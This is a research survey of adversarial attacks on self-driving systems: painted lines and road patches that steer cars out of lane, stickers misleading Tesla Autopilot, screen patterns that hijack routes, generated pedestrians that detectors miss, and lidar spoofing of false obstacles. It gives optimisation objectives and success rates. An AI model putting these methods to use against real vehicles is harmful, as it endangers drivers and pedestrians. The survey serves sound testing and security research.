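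An attacker in this setting can't simply follow a gradient, because the outcome depends on a whole simulated drive. Each trial took 20 to 40 seconds. Two lines whose positions and angles can vary independently already give 12,960 combinations on a fairly coarse grid. Boloor and colleagues therefore used *Bayesian optimisation*, a search method for functions that are expensive to evaluate. It fits a statistical model to the trials so far, which gives a predicted score and an uncertainty for every untried pattern δ. It then runs the pattern with the highest expected improvement,

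E[max(0, f(δ) − y_max)]

where f(δ) is the pattern's unknown score and y_max is the best score so far. Suppose the best score is 10. A pattern with a predicted score of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 has an expected improvement of 0.4, while one with a predicted score of 8 and a standard deviation of 5 has 1.15. The search tries the second pattern, because the uncertain option has more room to turn out well.

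The search also needs a score to maximise. A crash either happens or doesn't, which tells the search nothing about how close a failed pattern came, so the researchers tried three substitutes. If θₜ and pₜ are the steering angle and the car's position at frame t with the lines present, and θₜ⁰ and pₜ⁰ are the same quantities without them, the three scores are

steering sum = Σ θₜ (or its negative, to push the car left)
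absolute steering difference = Σ |θₜ − θₜ⁰|
path deviation = √(Σ ‖pₜ − pₜ⁰‖²)

The choice made an enormous difference, as these shares of 600 simulated runs show.

| Score maximised | Collisions, right turn | Collisions, straight road | In opposite lane, straight road | In opposite lane, left turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering sum | 9.5% | 0% | 1.0% | 81.8% |
| Path deviation | 24.0% | 2.5% | 76.2% | 35.4% |
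| Absolute steering difference | 95.2% | 7.5% | 77.3% | 99.8% |

No run on a left turn ended in a collision. Bayesian optimisation concentrates its trials on patterns similar to those that have already worked, so the figure of 95.2 per cent means that the search found a group of similar patterns that caused collisions and kept testing them. It is not the chance that a black line on a bend makes this network crash. The table shows that such patterns exist for right turns, and that collisions were much harder to produce on a straight road.

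The steering sum did worst in most of these comparisons, although it seems the obvious score for an attacker who wants the car to turn the wrong way. The network's training had included drives that began from slightly displaced positions, so it had learned to steer back to its lane, and these corrections cancel the swerve in the sum. Suppose that the correct steering is zero in four successive frames and that an attack produces 0.3, 0.3, −0.3 and −0.3, as the car swerves and then recovers. The steering sum is 0, the same as with no attack, while the absolute difference is 1.2. On the straight road, Boloor and colleagues found almost the same steering sum for successful attacks, failed attacks and normal driving. On the left turn, a successful attack also changed the throttle, which carried the car further along its route and again obscured the attack's effect on the sum. The absolute difference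 avoids the cancellation, but an attacker who uses it can't control which way the car swerves.

To find out why the lines worked, Boloor and colleagues used *network deconvolution*, which traces activity inside a network back to pixels in the image. They kept the 200 strongest activations in the fifth convolutional layer, set the others to zero and ran the layer operations in reverse. On a normal right turn, the strongest pixels lay along the curving yellow centre line, and the network steered right with an output of 0.58. With the black lines present, the strongest pixels lay on those lines, and the network steered left with an output of −0.18. On a normal left turn, the strongest pixels lay along the kerb, and the output was −0.24. The pixel patterns for the black lines and the kerb looked alike, so the researchers concluded that the network had responded to the painted lines as it would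 to a kerb and steered away from them.

This account is plausible and would explain why crude lines with no fine pattern can be enough. But it rests on one frame from each of three drives, and a picture of strong activations does not prove that they caused the steering. Boloor and colleagues call the kerb explanation speculation.

### Stickers in front of a Tesla

Most lane-keeping systems on sale at the time worked differently. According to *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020), they used a network to detect the lane lines, ordinary code to plot a path down the middle, and a controller to steer along it. An attacker therefore had to change the shape of the detected lane.

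In March 2019, *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot*, by China's Tencent Keen Security Lab, described an attempt to mislead a commercial car by altering road markings. The researchers first tried to hide a real lane line from the car's lane detector. Patches around the line worked, but even the smallest effective change was so conspicuous that a driver would probably notice it. They concluded that the lane detector was robust, and suspected that Tesla had trained it on many worn, broken and partly covered lines.

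That suggested the opposite attack, because a detector that can complete a broken line from a few fragments may also detect a line where there are only fragments. The researchers stuck small markers on the ground at an intersection, and the car, in automatic steering mode, followed them as a continuation of its lane into the lane for oncoming traffic. As with the cars that remember signs, a feature that protects against hiding attacks made a creation attack easier. Jing, Tang and colleagues (2021) studied this weakness further in *Too Good to Be Safe*, a follow-up involving the same laboratory, and again misled a car in automatic steering mode.

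The 2019 report describes one arrangement of stickers and gives no success rate, so it shows that the failure was possible but not how often it would happen. Tesla's reply, which Tencent Keen Security Lab published with its findings, did not dispute the result but called it "not a real-world concern given that a driver can easily override Autopilot".

### Road patches and the driver's reaction time

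Sato and colleagues addressed this objection by counting an attack as successful only if it pushed the car out of its lane within 2.5 seconds, a common figure for drivers' average reaction time to a road hazard. To leave its lane, the car had to move sideways 0.735 metres on a highway or 0.285 metres on a local road. They attacked OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that owners can install in many ordinary cars, using a patch on the road patterned to look like dirt. They left the real lane lines visible so that a human driver would still see the correct lane.

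Their analysis explains why a large error in one frame has so little effect. On the cars they studied, the software limits changes in the steering angle to 0.25 degrees every hundredth of a second. If an attacked frame produces a steering command of 90 degrees, the steering can move by only 1.25 degrees before the next frame arrives. At 45 miles an hour, that shifts the car sideways by about 0.3 millimetres. Zhou and colleagues set their threshold for danger at a 19.8-degree error after a third of a second, but at that rate the steering would need about 0.8 seconds to turn that far.

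The patch therefore has to work in many successive frames, and those frames depend on how far the attack has already moved the car. DeepBillboard and PhysGAN optimised over recorded approaches, which didn't change in response to the steering error. Sato and colleagues instead repeated a short calculation for each frame:

1. Insert the current patch into the recorded frame and run the lane-centring system to get a steering command.
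2. Use a standard model of vehicle motion to work out where that command would take the car.
3. Shift and rotate the next recorded frame to approximate the view from the new position.

They then adjusted the patch and ran the whole drive again. This approximates a closed loop using only one ordinary recording of the road.

Gradients can't pass through all of the controller's calculations, so Sato and colleagues replaced the steering angle with the slope of the planned path, which gradients can reach. They added up this slope at points along the path and over all frames, and adjusted the patch to make the total as large as possible in one direction. They call this "lane bending". A penalty on the strength of the pattern kept it faint.

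In 80 scenarios made from real recordings, the attack succeeded 97.5 per cent of the time with the faintest patterns and every time with stronger ones. The car left its lane after 0.9 seconds on average. A version that averaged over random views of the patch but ignored the car's drift never succeeded with the shortest patches, while the full method succeeded in 66 per cent of scenarios. With the longest patches, the rates were 50 and 100 per cent. Averaging over viewpoints had been enough to make an image classifier mistake a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle, but this patch also had to keep working from the positions the car reached as the patch steered it off course.

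Sato and colleagues also tested white lines painted across the same area, a stronger form of the Tencent attack. The lines succeeded in only 2.5 per cent of scenarios with the shortest area and 54 per cent with the longest. The Tencent stickers had worked at an intersection with no lane lines, and on a marked road a few false fragments of line would probably have had little effect.

The researchers did not put a full-size patch in front of a moving car. They tested the parts of the attack separately:

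- **From print to steering command.** They printed a model road and patch at one-twelfth scale and placed the OpenPilot camera in front of them. The system's steering command was 24.5 degrees to the left, close to the 23.4 degrees that they had calculated. Without the patch, it was 0.9 degrees to the right.
- **From steering to collision.** In a driving simulator, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every run, from 18 starting positions in each of two scenarios.
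- **Other safety features.** They fed a recorded attack into the output of the lane detector of a Toyota Camry, which then hit cardboard boxes beside the lane in all 10 trials. It hit none in 10 trials without the attack.

The car's other systems helped little in the Camry trials. The lane-departure warning did not sound because it relied on the same lane detector. The collision warning sounded in five trials, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and the automatic emergency brake never engaged. The trials do not show whether a real patch would fool the camera.

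This is a good but incomplete answer to Tesla's claim that drivers can easily intervene. A car that leaves its lane after 0.9 seconds has not yet crashed, and on an empty road a driver who reacts at 2.5 seconds may still recover. The attack also assumes that the attacker knows the system in detail. Patches designed for one version of OpenPilot's lane detector worked on other versions 63 per cent of the time on average, and Sato and colleagues did not test any other manufacturer's system.

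*On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (Sato and Chen, 2021) evaluated four major types of lane detector under attack. Sato and Chen found that the scores developers usually use to compare detectors, which measure how accurately a model locates lane lines in images, did not reflect how robust the model was in end-to-end driving.

### From a wrong turn to a chosen route

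*Route hijacking* requires much more control than pushing a car out of its lane, which takes only an error in roughly the right direction. The attacker has to make the car take a specific turn and otherwise drive normally.

Boloor and colleagues tried this with their black lines at a three-way junction in CARLA. They recorded the car's steering angles under the attacker's preferred command, such as "turn right". They then restored the original command, such as "go straight", and searched for lines that made the car's steering match the recorded angles as closely as possible. An attempt counted only if the car completed the new turn without a collision or other infraction.

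| Original manoeuvre | Hijacked manoeuvre | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Straight | 25.9% |
| Left | Straight | 23.7% |
| Straight | Right | 14.8% |
| Left | Right | 14.3% |
| Right | Left | 1.4% |
| Straight | Left | 0.0% |

Lines on the road could thus override an explicit navigation command, but the attack was limited to one junction and a fixed pattern. The attacker could not adjust the lines if the car responded too weakly.

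Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash*, gave the attacker that ability. In their JackZebra attack, a vehicle drives ahead of the victim with a screen and a camera on its rear. The researchers first prepare a small set of patterns, each designed to make the victim's model steer by a particular amount. During the drive, the attacking vehicle estimates the victim's heading and distance from the chosen route, then displays the pattern that should bring it closer. If the victim turns too little, the screen switches to a stronger pattern. At red lights and stop signs, the attacker turns the screen off so that the victim stops as usual.

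To make the patterns work in varied surroundings, Sun and colleagues solve a nested problem:

minimise over δ [ maximise over δ_b, δ_s: loss(δ, δ_b, δ_s) ]

The loss measures how far the victim's planned path is from the one the attacker wants. The inner search looks for small changes to the background (δ_b) and to signals such as the GPS target (δ_s) that make the pattern fail, and the outer search adjusts the pattern δ to succeed despite them. This nesting, which Mądry and colleagues used to train robust models, makes the attack robust here.

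Sun and colleagues attacked two end-to-end models driving in CARLA: SimLingo, a vision-language-action model, and TCP, a smaller network that predicts waypoints. They tested 39 routes with up to three junctions each. At every junction, the attacker wanted the model to take a different direction from the one on its planned route. A hijack succeeded if the model reached the attacker's destination.

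| Junctions on the route | SimLingo | TCP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| 2 | 12 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| 3 | 10 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| Total | 34 of 39 | 34 of 39 |

The 2019 study's best result of 26 per cent can't be compared directly with the 87 per cent reported in 2026, because the two studies count different things. Boloor and colleagues' percentages appear to be shares of the attack patterns they tried. They found at least one working pattern for five of the six manoeuvres. The main advance since then is that an attacker can now sustain control over several junctions, against models that keep steering back towards their own route.

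Feedback probably accounts for much of that. After the pattern changed, SimLingo's steering moved in the intended direction only 73 per cent of the time and TCP's about 78 per cent, compared with about half by chance. A single pattern therefore does not reliably control the steering, but the attacker can observe a failure and try again. The lead vehicle may also contribute. The main results include no comparison with a vehicle showing a blank screen, so they do not separate the effect of the patterns from any tendency of the models to follow the car in front.

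The attack needs a clear view of the screen. On one route tested under 14 combinations of weather and light, it failed in three. Heavy rain blurred the pattern in two, and in the third a low sun reflected off the lead vehicle and changed the pattern's colours. Some routes failed for reasons unrelated to the patterns, including simulator crashes and roads too narrow for the two vehicles to keep their positions.

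Most of these tests assumed access to the victim model's parameters. Patterns designed for one version of TCP also worked on two related versions. They succeeded fully on all four test routes against the first and on two of the four against the second, which still covered 79 per cent of one remaining route and 89 per cent of the other. These results show transfer between closely related models, but not to an unknown commercial system.

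The physical evidence is even more limited. Sun and colleagues used two small model cars indoors, with a phone displaying the patterns and TCP computing the victim car's steering. In the first room, the victim car had instructions to go straight. Its average steering angle was 1.4 degrees without a pattern, −20.5 degrees with the "left" pattern and 13.1 degrees with the "right" one. The patterns could therefore steer a real camera-driven vehicle left and right, but the test had no road network or competing route.

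Complete driving systems also have rules outside the network, such as the check against the next GPS target. In 2025, Wong and colleagues tested whether steering patches still work against such safeguards. A test that counts collisions and lane departures would have given good scores to most of the hijacked drives in the simulated comparison of traffic violations. The hijacked cars ran no red lights, and their only recorded offences were two incomplete stops at stop signs.

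## Generated pedestrians as tests and as attacks, from 2017

A self-driving car's most important task is to avoid people, but developers have little data on the moments when people are most at risk. Pedestrian datasets mostly record ordinary traffic, in which people walk along the pavement. They seldom include children playing in the street, people tripping or pedestrians crossing while looking at a phone, and nobody can safely stage such scenes in front of a moving car. Since 2017 researchers have tried to fill this gap with generated pedestrians, at first mainly to train detectors and later also to test driving systems and search for failures.

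### Putting a person into a street image

To measure the problem, Huang and Ramanan (2017), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, searched the web for phrases such as "pedestrian fall" and "dangerous bike rider". They found only 951 usable images and kept half for testing. A leading detector trained on Caltech, a standard pedestrian dataset, missed 54.5 per cent of the people in the test half at a threshold that allowed one false detection per ten images.

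Huang and Ramanan then made more training data with a game engine. A list of numbers z specifies each scene: the background photograph, the lighting, and the position and pose of four to eight figures. Random choices of z often produce scenes that look nothing like real dangerous ones. The researchers therefore trained a discriminator to distinguish 500 real dangerous scenes from 1,000 rendered ones, rendered 8,000 more, and kept those that the discriminator rated most likely to be real. They called these images "adversarial imposters", using "adversarial" in the GAN sense, although the method has no trained generator.

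| Training data, in order of use | People missed |
|---|---|
| Rendered scenes only | 83.5% |
| Real dangerous scenes only | 72.4% |
| Rendered, then real | 48.5% |
| Rendered, then real mixed with imposters | 46.0% |
| Rendered, then real mixed with imposters, then real | 42.5% |

Most of the gain came simply from combining rendered and real images. Selecting imposters reduced the error by a few more points, though the last row also includes an extra round of training. The final detector did not do well on ordinary Caltech scenes. Several detectors ranked in the same order on the imposters as on the real dangerous scenes. This side result is more useful for testing, because it suggests that generated images can help a developer choose between detectors.

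Ouyang, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Pedestrian-Synthesis-GAN*, trained a GAN to draw the person directly into a street photograph. They cut out a square around a real pedestrian, covered the pedestrian with a rectangle of random noise, and had the generator G fill the rectangle. Two discriminators receive the result. D_b gets the whole square, which pushes G to continue the road and the lighting smoothly across the rectangle's edge. D_p gets only the filled rectangle, which pushes G towards a convincing human shape. The full loss is

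L(G, D_b) + L(G, D_p) + λ · ‖y − G(x)‖₁

where x is the square with the noise, y is the original photograph, and the last term measures how far the generated pixels are from the original ones. An earlier GAN with a single discriminator mostly produced murky outlines. Because the researchers choose where the noise goes, every generated pedestrian comes with an exact label.

A Faster R-CNN detector trained on 1,826 real images from the Cityscapes dataset had an average precision of 60.1 out of 100. Adding 5,000 generated pedestrians raised it to 61.8, and adding 8,000 raised it slightly less. The gain was larger with 1,000 real images, from 52.7 to 56.2. Ouyang and colleagues also tested the detector on a different dataset, where the generated pedestrians helped more than the new backgrounds did. Adding 650 images with generated pedestrians raised the score from 43.8 to 46.4, while adding 650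 street images without people raised it only to 44.1.

Realistic pedestrians are not necessarily hard to detect, however. A detector trained on 300 Cityscapes images scored 90.1 on the generated pedestrians and 47.1 on real test images. Ouyang and colleagues took the high score as a sign of quality. The two sets of images are not matched, but the gap suggests a problem for testers, because a generator that learns what pedestrians usually look like will mostly produce typical ones.

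In 2021 Vobecký, Hurych and colleagues, in *Artificial Dummies for Urban Dataset Augmentation*, gave the user control over what appears. They named their generator DummyNet after the dolls that car makers use to test emergency braking, which have a fixed pose and uniform clothing. DummyNet takes three inputs: a pose given as 17 body points, a picture that sets the person's appearance, and a background scene. A separate network estimates a mask M, which gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1 according to whether the person covers it. The final image is

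M · (generated person) + (1 − M) ·

The discriminator compares this composite with real images. Another loss term compares the generated person's appearance with the input picture, so that changing the picture changes the clothes.

The clearest gain was on night scenes. A detector trained only on labelled daytime images had an average miss rate of 41.9 per cent on them, and adding DummyNet's people to the training images reduced it to 25.0 per cent. Pasting in people cut out of existing photographs reduced it to 27.8 per cent, so the GAN accounts for only about three points of the improvement. Adding more generated images did not always help. A small classifier trained on 100 real images missed 68 per cent of people at a fixed false-alarm rate. It missed 43 per cent with 75 generated images added, but 64 per cent with 500. Vobecký and colleagues suspect that generated and real people still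 differ in ways that affect training. They hoped that such images would eventually help validate driving systems too, but their experiments covered only training.

### Testing without a known right answer

Testers can check a detector's output because they know where the generated person stands. Steering output is harder to check, since several angles may be acceptable for one image and nobody has driven through the altered scene to record one. The standard solution in software engineering is *metamorphic testing*, which checks a relation between two outputs instead of checking either one alone. For example, someone who doesn't know the sine of 0.7 can still test a sine function by checking that sin(−0.7) = −sin(0.7).

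Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to steering networks in a tool called DeepTest. It takes a recorded road image and changes its brightness or contrast, blurs it, shifts or rotates it, or adds fog or rain with photo-editing filters. Small changes of this kind should hardly affect the steering. Demanding exactly the same output would be too strict, because the networks make small errors even on unaltered images. DeepTest therefore accepts an output if

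(θ̂ − θ_t)² ≤ λ · MSE

Here θ̂ is the human driver's steering angle for the original image and θ_t is the network's output for the altered one. MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images, and λ sets the tolerance.

Tian and colleagues scaled the steering angles so that 1 stands for 25 degrees, and measured an MSE of 0.06 for Chauffeur, one of the networks they tested. With λ = 5, DeepTest allows a squared error of up to 5 × 0.06 = 0.30, which corresponds to an error of about 0.55, or 13.7 degrees. Suppose the human drove straight ahead. If the network steers by 10 degrees after DeepTest adds rain to the image, the squared error is 0.4² = 0.16 and the output passes. At 15 degrees it is 0.6² = 0.36, and DeepTest reports an error. With λ = 1, the limit drops to about 6 degrees and both outputs fail.

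The number of reported errors depends heavily on the choice of λ. Across three networks, DeepTest reported 6,133 errors in rain with λ = 1 and 63 with λ = 10. The rule also allows larger errors for worse networks, because a larger MSE raises the limit. For Epoch, which had an MSE of 0.10, λ = 5 allows an error of almost 18 degrees.

At λ = 5 the total for all changes was 6,339, of which 4,112 came from one network, Rambo, in fog. Tian and colleagues looked through the reports and judged 130 to be false alarms, in which the output was safe. They also retrained Epoch on some of the foggy and rainy images, and its error on foggy images not used in training fell from 0.18 to 0.10. The tests covered only steering because the networks did not control braking.

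Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepRoad*, objected that DeepTest's weather looked unrealistic. Its fog resembled a dimmed photograph mixed with smoke, and its rain was a set of lines drawn over the scene. They argued that if a network failed on such an image, a tester could hardly tell whether the network or the test was at fault.

To address this, they trained a GAN-based image translator called UNIT on ordinary driving images and on frames from YouTube videos of heavy snow and hard rain. UNIT encodes a sunny image in a form that both kinds of weather share, and a snow generator turns the code into a snowy version of the same road. A discriminator compares the generated snow with real snowy frames. Zhang and colleagues counted an inconsistency whenever a network's steering for the two versions differed by more than a set angle.

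| Network | Snow, over 10° | Snow, over 40° | Rain, over 10° | Rain, over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 11,635 | 10,239 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur | 4,839 | 653 | 710 | 71 |
| Rwightman | 334 | 14 | 656 | 0 |

The row for Autumn is strange because every rainy image that moved its steering by more than 10 degrees moved it by more than 40. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn is unstable because it does not use earlier frames the way Chauffeur does. Another possible cause is that Autumn works from optical flow, the apparent motion between successive images, while UNIT converts each image separately. Textures may therefore jump from one generated frame to the next in a way that no camera would record. If so, each rainy image could look convincing by itself while the motion computed from the sequence is wrong, and part of the count would be due to the image conversion rather than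 to a fault in Autumn.

### When the output ought to change

DeepRoad's relation suits steering, but a careful driver would slow down in heavy snow. With a pedestrian in the lane, the relation reverses altogether. Let x be a scene with a clear road and x⁺ the same scene with a person in the car's path. The planned speed v should now satisfy

v(x⁺) < v(x)

and a network whose output stays the same has failed. Tests of the two kinds catch opposite faults. A network that ignores its camera passes every weather test and fails every pedestrian test, while one that brakes at any change in the image does the reverse. A tester needs both.

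The reversed relation is harder to specify because the right response to a pedestrian depends on where the person is, where they are heading and how fast the car is going, whereas in fog the steering should stay almost the same. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour that has to stop within 20 metres must brake at about 4.8 metres per second squared. A network that slows the car to only 49 kilometres an hour satisfies the inequality, but the car still hits the pedestrian. If the person is standing well back on the pavement, the car may not need to slow at all.

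*AUTOMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) derives relations of this kind from traffic law. Language models turn each of 38 German and 72 Californian traffic rules into a road type, a change to the scene and an expected response. For example, the rule about steady red lights becomes the relation that a car approaching an intersection should slow down if the tester adds a red light. Another model describes each recorded scene so that the program can choose a relation that fits. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in many small steps, then draws the new object, such as a pedestrian, into the image. A video model trained on driving footage extends the edited image into a short sequence.

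The researchers applied this to 384 short recordings from Germany and California and detected up to 20.55 per cent more violations than with the methods they compared it to. The expected response is still only "slow down", with no amount specified, so a very small reduction in speed would pass.

Liang and colleagues concede that their sequences may not match the real world exactly, but argue that the important content survives and that a system which fails to slow for a pedestrian is unsafe regardless. This is a fair reply to complaints about a slightly wrong shadow, but a weaker one to the concern that the network may be reacting to the way the video model renders the road. The original sequence is a recording and the altered one is a generated video, so the two can differ in much more than the pedestrian. Generating a second video from the unedited image would give a proper counterfactual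 pair.

### Searching a generator for failures

The tests above use whatever the generator happens to produce. In 2020 two groups searched for generated objects on which a detector fails.

Kotuliak, Schönborn and Dan, in *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models*, took an existing GAN that draws company logos and looked for logos that detectors would mistake for traffic signs. Unlike PhysGAN's generator, this one stays fixed, and only its input z changes. At each step the program pastes the logo G(z) into a street image, runs the detector and adjusts z to lower

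−Σᵢ log P(box i shows a sign of class c) + κ · D(z)

The first term falls as the detector becomes more confident that it sees the chosen sign. The second keeps the logo looking like a logo. The GAN's training used random inputs with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and it draws unnatural images for inputs that stray far from that pattern. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in z, then

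D(z) = log(1/σ) + (σ² + μ²)/2 − 1/2

With μ = 0, this is zero for σ = 1 and 0.81 for σ = 2. Without the penalty, the search found logos that looked artificial.

The search succeeded within 2,000 steps in 67 and 76 per cent of attempts against two versions of Faster R-CNN, but in only 5 per cent against SSD, a faster detector. Logos designed for one detector misled another 17 to 64 per cent of the time. Kotuliak and colleagues also printed nine logos on office paper and photographed them from six positions. The two Faster R-CNN detectors classified many of them as signs, often with 99 per cent confidence, while neither of two ordinary logos misled a detector from any position. A company logo on a van or a shopfront would attract less suspicion than the bright patterns of DeepBillboard. The experiment did not include pedestrians or a moving car.

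Shetty, Fritz and Schiele, in *Towards Automated Testing and Robustification by Semantic Adversarial Data Generation*, edited objects that were already in a photograph, including people. Their network separates an object's shape from its appearance. The attack keeps the shape and pose, and searches for an appearance that makes the YOLOv3 detector fail. To stop the search from producing meaningless patterns, the researchers allow only mixtures of real examples. For each part k of the object, the new appearance code is

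V_k = Σⱼ αⱼₖ · Vⱼₖ

where Vⱼₖ is the code for that part in the j-th example, and the weights αⱼₖ are positive and add up to 1. If the jackets in three example photographs had brightness codes of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the new jacket's code would have to lie between 0.2 and 0.9. The trousers have weights of their own and can follow a different example.

YOLOv3's mean average precision on the real images was 81.2. It fell to 62.4 when the researchers changed the appearance of one object per image, to 59.5 when they also moved the object, and to 46.5 when they changed and moved two. Some edited objects blended into the background, and others took on a colour that the detector associated with another class. The images came from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, not from a driving dataset.

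Shetty and colleagues then asked people to look at 250 real and 250 edited objects. A majority of three judges accepted the label for 99 per cent of the real objects and 93 per cent of the edited ones, so the edits rarely changed what an object appeared to be. The judges also rated how typical each object looked, from 1 (very unusual) to 5. Most real objects scored 4 or 5, while the edited ones tended to score 2 or 3. On real objects, YOLOv3's accuracy was above 70 per cent for those that scored 5 but only 35 to 40 per cent for those that scored between 1 and 3, so a good part of the drop may reflect a real weakness with unusual appearances. Some of it may come from the redrawing, which works at a resolution of 128 by 128 pixels. Testing a set of objects redrawn without any search for failure would have shown how much.

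The method worked less well on BDD100k, a dataset of American street scenes. The dataset has only ten classes, and they are very different from each other, so making the detector confuse one with another required drastic, unrealistic changes. Shetty and colleagues got more plausible images when they tried only to make the detector miss the object.

### Pedestrians optimised to be missed

Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-OBJ*, searched for generated pedestrians that both a camera detector and a camera–lidar fusion detector would miss. A printed pattern has no effect on lidar, but a three-dimensional pedestrian has a surface that the camera records and a shape that the lidar measures.

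The search works on words. A fixed prompt asks for a standing person, a second prompt changes the shape ("with a bag in hand") and a third sets the style of clothing and image. A text-to-image model draws the person from four sides, and another program turns the pictures into a 3D object. Li and colleagues insert the object 5 to 15 metres in front of the car in scenes from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, by rendering it into the camera image and simulating the laser echoes it would return. They run both detectors with the person turned to each of four angles. A language model sees the resulting scores and proposes one change to the wording, which the program keeps only if it lowers

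average over angles of [max(s_C − θ_C, 0) + max(s_F − θ_F, 0)] + 0.1 · N + 0.1 · V

Here s_C and s_F are the confidence with which the camera and fusion detectors find the pedestrian, and θ_C and θ_F are the thresholds below which they discard a detection. If a threshold is 0.3 and the detector's scores at the four angles are 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, they contribute 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 0. Lowering a score that is already below the threshold doesn't change its contribution, so the search concentrates on the angles at which the detector still finds the person. N penalises pedestrians whose size is unusual or whose 3D shape differs from all of 71,073 real examples. V is the standard deviation of the attack's loss across the angles and discourages solutions that work from only one side.

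Testing one candidate takes eight queries, because two detectors each process four views. The attack was run on 50 moments from ten scenes, with a budget of 800 queries, or about 100 candidates, for each moment. It is a black-box attack because the program receives only boxes and scores.

| Generated pedestrian | Missed by camera | Missed by fusion | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not optimised | 5% | 20% | 1% |
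| Random changes of wording | 14% | 35% | 14% |
| Optimised against camera only | 78% | 23% | 20% |
| Optimised against fusion only | 15% | 87% | 14% |
| Optimised against both | 68% | 96% | 64% |

The first row, a control, shows that most of the effect comes from the search rather than from the pedestrians being synthetic. The pedestrians also transferred to other detectors. Both detectors missed 54 per cent of them with a different camera detector and 66 per cent with a different fusion detector. The language model contributed less than the method's name suggests, since a simple search that always took the best available change reached 61 per cent with the same budget.

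Two details make the result less dramatic. First, Li and colleagues attribute the attack's success to the way the sensors' data are combined, but the miss rates give no sign that the two detectors tend to fail together. One misses 68 per cent of cases and the other 96, so both must miss at least 64 per cent, which is the overlap observed. Second, a detection counts only if its box overlaps the true one by more than half, measured as the shared volume divided by the combined volume. For a box 70 centimetres wide, a sideways shift of 24 centimetres is enough to turn a detection into a miss, although a car would probably still brake for a person detected that far to the left. This strict definition may help to explain why the fusion detector missed a fifth of the ordinary generated pedestrians at close range.

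All these tests used rendered data rather than physical stand-ins, such as a mannequin dressed to match the prompts, and the simulated echoes came from a simplified model of a lidar. Each pedestrian also had to escape detection at only one distance and one moment. To keep a tracker from ever starting a track, the pedestrian would have to escape detection for almost the car's entire approach.

### A weak model or an odd image

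A detector may fail on a generated pedestrian because the detector is weak or because the picture is flawed, and searching for failures makes the two causes harder to separate. Suppose one in fifty of a generator's pedestrians has a defect that would confuse any detector, such as a leg that dissolves into the road. A tester who picks one pedestrian at random will rarely get a defective one. A search through 100 candidates has an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one, and will then select it because the detector fails on it. Agent-OBJ shows this tendency. Without its penalty for unnatural shapes, the share of pedestrians that both detectors missed rose from 64 to 80 per cent, and their average distance from real pedestrian shapes tripled.

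The penalty limits this only to the extent that it measures the relevant properties. In Agent-OBJ, it compares 3D shapes and doesn't directly measure whether the clothing looks real. For the generated logos, it keeps z within the GAN's usual input range, so an adversarial logo looks only as natural as the GAN's other logos. Human judges are a better check on appearance, but they can't judge a lidar point cloud.

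Retraining gives indirect evidence that some of the failures are real weaknesses. Shetty and colleagues trained YOLOv3 further on its own failures and tested it on real photographs. It scored 46.9 on ordinary photographs, compared with 46.2 for a version trained further on real images alone, and 39.8 compared with 38.8 on a set that shows objects in unusual situations. If the failures had come only from drawing errors, there would be little reason to expect training on them to help with real images. The gains are small, though, and an average improvement doesn't show that any particular failure is real. Showing that requires reproducing the failure with a real object, as Kotuliak and colleagues did with their printed logos. Agent-OBJ's prompts describe clothes and bags in ordinary words, so testers could try the same with a dummy on a test track.

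There is little evidence that generated pedestrians can directly cause bad steering or braking. PhysGAN used a GAN to attack steering networks, but it generated roadside signs. Agent-OBJ optimises pedestrians to cause failures, but its experiment tests only the detector. AutoMT checks whether a driving model slows down for an added pedestrian, but it doesn't search for the pedestrian that the model handles worst, and its tests are open-loop. ReactBench-AD, a later benchmark, tests how end-to-end planners respond to an inserted pedestrian.

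## Obstacles that are not there, from 2019

Generated pedestrians exist only in a tester's data, so an attacker who wants a car to brake for nothing has to create the false obstacle from outside, through the car's sensors. Lidar seemed a good safeguard against this because it measures distance directly. A picture of a pedestrian may mislead a camera, but a lidar measures it as a flat surface at its true distance. When Cao and colleagues published their study of Apollo in 2019, nearly all makers of self-driving cars used lidar, and the field generally considered it more important for safety than cameras.

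### From a false echo to a false obstacle

An ordinary lidar cannot distinguish an echo of its own pulse from other light it receives. It records a point in the direction it fired, at a distance calculated from the delay. If an attacker's pulse arrives 40 nanoseconds after the lidar fires, the lidar records a point 6 metres away, even if the attacker is much further away. Older lidars also fire in a fixed sequence. An attacker who knows the sequence can time a pulse to follow a particular one from the lidar, and so choose the false point's height and, within a narrow range, its horizontal angle.

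The earliest attacks, which Cao and colleagues built on, could place false points only further away than the attacker's device. Later attackers could place them closer, but produced at most ten. Cao and colleagues produced about 100, of which 60 were stable, within a horizontal angle of 8 degrees.

They recorded these points indoors and added them to lidar data that Baidu had collected on streets in Sunnyvale, California. At first they did not tailor the points to Apollo's neural network. They inserted the recorded patterns unchanged, turned them to 100 different directions, and tried 100 random shapes of 160 points each. Apollo did not detect an obstacle in any of these tests. A real car a few metres ahead returns many more points over a much wider angle.

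The false points therefore had to exploit the network. Apollo discards grid cells with a low obstacle probability o and clusters with a low average confidence p, so the attacker needs both to be high. Cao and colleagues looked for the pattern that solves

minimise Σᵢ Mᵢ · (1 − pᵢ · oᵢ)

where the weight Mᵢ is largest at the place where the attacker wants the obstacle and falls off around it. A cell with p = 0.9 and o = 0.1 contributes 0.91 times its weight, almost as much as an empty cell, while a cell with 0.9 for both contributes only 0.19 times its weight.

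Because the attacker's laser could not place each point freely, the search only rotated a recorded pattern around the lidar, moved it nearer or further away, and stretched its height. Following the gradient from one starting position often got the search stuck, so the researchers started it from many combinations of rotation and distance.

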